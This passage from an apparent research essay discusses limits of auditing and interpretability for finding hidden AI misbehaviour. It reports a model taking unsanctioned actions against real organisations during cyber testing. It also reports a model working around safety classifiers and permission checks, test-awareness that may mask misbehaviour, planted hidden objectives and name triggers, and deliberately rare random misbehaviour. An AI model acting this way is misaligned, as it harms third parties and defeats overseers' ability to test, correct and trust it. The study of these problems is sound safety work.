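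The same uncertainty affects how people interpret incidents. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or test-awareness explains the change. If test-awareness fully explains it, the improvement would disappear in real use. More tests of the same kind can't settle the question, because the models would be expected to behave well in them under either explanation.

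Tests and real use can also overlap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A representation of being tested could easily activate in such a situation, even though the consequences were real.

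### Hidden objectives and planted triggers

Researchers can test whether auditors could find a dangerous mechanism by planting one in a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one team trained a language model to pursue an objective and not reveal it. The objective was to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then audited the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

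Several teams identified the objective and the specific biases, and their success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed, but because there was only one such team, other differences may have contributed. Access to the data plausibly helps because training examples contain the situations in which the model learned the behaviour, so an auditor can read them instead of guessing which prompts to try.

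A hidden objective may influence a model's answers on many ordinary prompts. If so, the components behind it can be active during an audit even if the model never mentions the objective, and the auditor's main problem is recognising what they do. Coverage is a worse problem with a planted trigger, because the relevant components may stay inactive until the trigger appears.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) gives a harmless example, a model that responded in German to 72% of test prompts containing the name Michael and to none with other names or no name. An auditor who didn't try "Michael" would have seen a normal English-speaking model. On those prompts, ablating any component that fires only on the name would have changed nothing.

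### Four obstacles to writing the prompts

These cases suggest four reasons why researchers may lack the prompts they need. It matters whether each one creates a stochastic violation of positivity, because more data can fix only that kind.

| Obstacle | Kind of violation | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is unknown | Stochastic for common words, in effect deterministic for arbitrary strings | Training data, larger samples, prompt search |
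| Nobody can imitate the situation convincingly | In effect deterministic for artificial tests | Records of real cases, more realistic tests |
| The prompts are too hazardous to write | Deterministic while the restriction lasts | Authorised testers, harmless substitutes |
| The real traffic is private | Deterministic for outsiders | Studies by the developer, access for auditors |

**Unknown triggers.** "Michael" is a common name, so a large sample of user traffic would almost certainly include it. An arbitrary trigger phrase is much harder to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. The positivity violation is technically stochastic, but no realistic random sample would fix it. Training data would help if it contains the phrase. Otherwise, researchers can try a guided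 search or force suspicious components on, with the limits already described.

Some behaviour may be rare without any identifiable trigger. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A random sample of 4,100 completions would have at least a 66% chance of containing no such case. This positivity violation is stochastic, so monitoring more completions fixes it.

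A model could also try to misbehave at random, so rarely that a small test would miss it. To see whether models can do this, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action 1% of the time and drew 4,000 samples in each of five settings. When the prompt contained a random string or explained how to make one, Mythos 5.1 took the action at a rate above zero but below the target. In the other three settings, neither it nor any other model tested ever took the action. This strategy therefore looks difficult for current models unless something supplies the randomness.

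Researchers can instruct a model to lie, but they care more about the lies it tells without instructions, and the situations that produce those are hard to imitate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares the two kinds of lie. Subtracting a direction found in prompts that instruct the model to deceive lowered a score for spontaneous fabrication from 6.2 to 1.3, while random directions of the same strength gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. For deception by omission, the score fell from 49.7 to 17.4, while random directions gave scores between 44.7 and 59.9.

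The imitation was useful in this case, although directions taken from the model's responses worked less reliably than those taken from the prompts. At a higher strength, one of the response directions raised the omission score to 61.1. Researchers could check the imitation only because they also had examples of spontaneous deception, and they would have no such examples for a situation that has never arisen.

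Researchers can use records of real cases instead of prompts that imitate them. For example, a researcher could replay the transcript of each of the nine runs from the UK institute's evaluation up to the moment before an unsanctioned action, ablate a component, and see whether the model still takes that action. But replays cover only situations that have already happened, and collecting more transcripts of ordinary use can't add situations that don't yet exist.

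Researchers can usually study refusal without dangerous details, because a short request for a weapon is enough to make a model refuse. But studying how a model solves a step in making that weapon might require prompts that few people should write or read. The model could process such prompts, so the positivity violation comes from rules about who may run the experiment, and authorised specialists can remove it by running the prompts.

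They may also face refusals from the model. For some biological and chemical evaluations, Anthropic therefore used a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful. This makes more of the relevant behaviour observable, but in a model with different weights. A component could have a different effect in the released model, where refusal mechanisms are also active. Using harmless substitutes, such as questions about ordinary chemistry, requires a similar assumption that a component has the same effect on those prompts as on hazardous ones.

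An outside researcher can't include conversations that only the developer may read, no matter how many other prompts they collect. The developer may have no positivity violation. It could run the coverage check and the ablations itself, then publish the counts and average effects for each context without the conversations.

Access to records doesn't guarantee complete coverage, however, and outside scrutiny can help expose what a developer has overlooked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents and found three. While preparing transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar severity. The transcripts were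 mostly records of Anthropic's own tests and training, not private conversations with customers.

### Detecting a mechanism before it acts

Interpretability is attractive partly because it might reveal a dangerous mechanism before anyone sees its effects. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers could use a model's internal behaviour on ordinary inputs to predict which other inputs will cause trouble, then test those inputs before release. They argue that this requires claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

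One of their examples shows how coverage affects such a prediction. Suppose that in a small set of translation examples, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires on all these examples might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or to men, which would be harmless. To tell which, the researcher needs a prompt that separates the two, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor. Researchers can use interpretability to work out which prompts to write, but they still need those prompts to test the prediction.

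Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Activation readouts have revealed test-awareness that models never stated, and the attention patterns Li and colleagues studied predicted behaviour on unfamiliar strings. Researchers can also examine a model's weights without any prompt. A mechanism can therefore be detected without causing harm, as long as some part of it is active on available inputs or recognisable in the weights.

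The more cautious view, which follows from Joshi and colleagues' account of refusal, is that an intervention provides assurance only for the prompts tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows somewhat similar caution. It argues that unknown severe misalignment across all contexts is "very unlikely", but for unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. Its stated limitations include that test-awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

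The optimistic and cautious views mostly concern different tasks. The optimistic view is stronger for showing that a dangerous mechanism exists, since a single prompt on which a component fires and causes harm is enough. Ruling one out requires researchers to cover every relevant context or have an argument from the weights that holds without prompts, so the cautious view is stronger there.

An auditing exercise could test how well interpretability methods detect a mechanism without prompts that activate it. The organisers would plant a trigger in a model, then give auditors the model's weights and a large collection of ordinary text, but no training data and no prompt containing the trigger. If several independent teams found the mechanism that responds to the trigger, and did not report one in control models without a trigger, that would be good evidence that interpretability can detect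 a mechanism that the auditors' prompts never activate.
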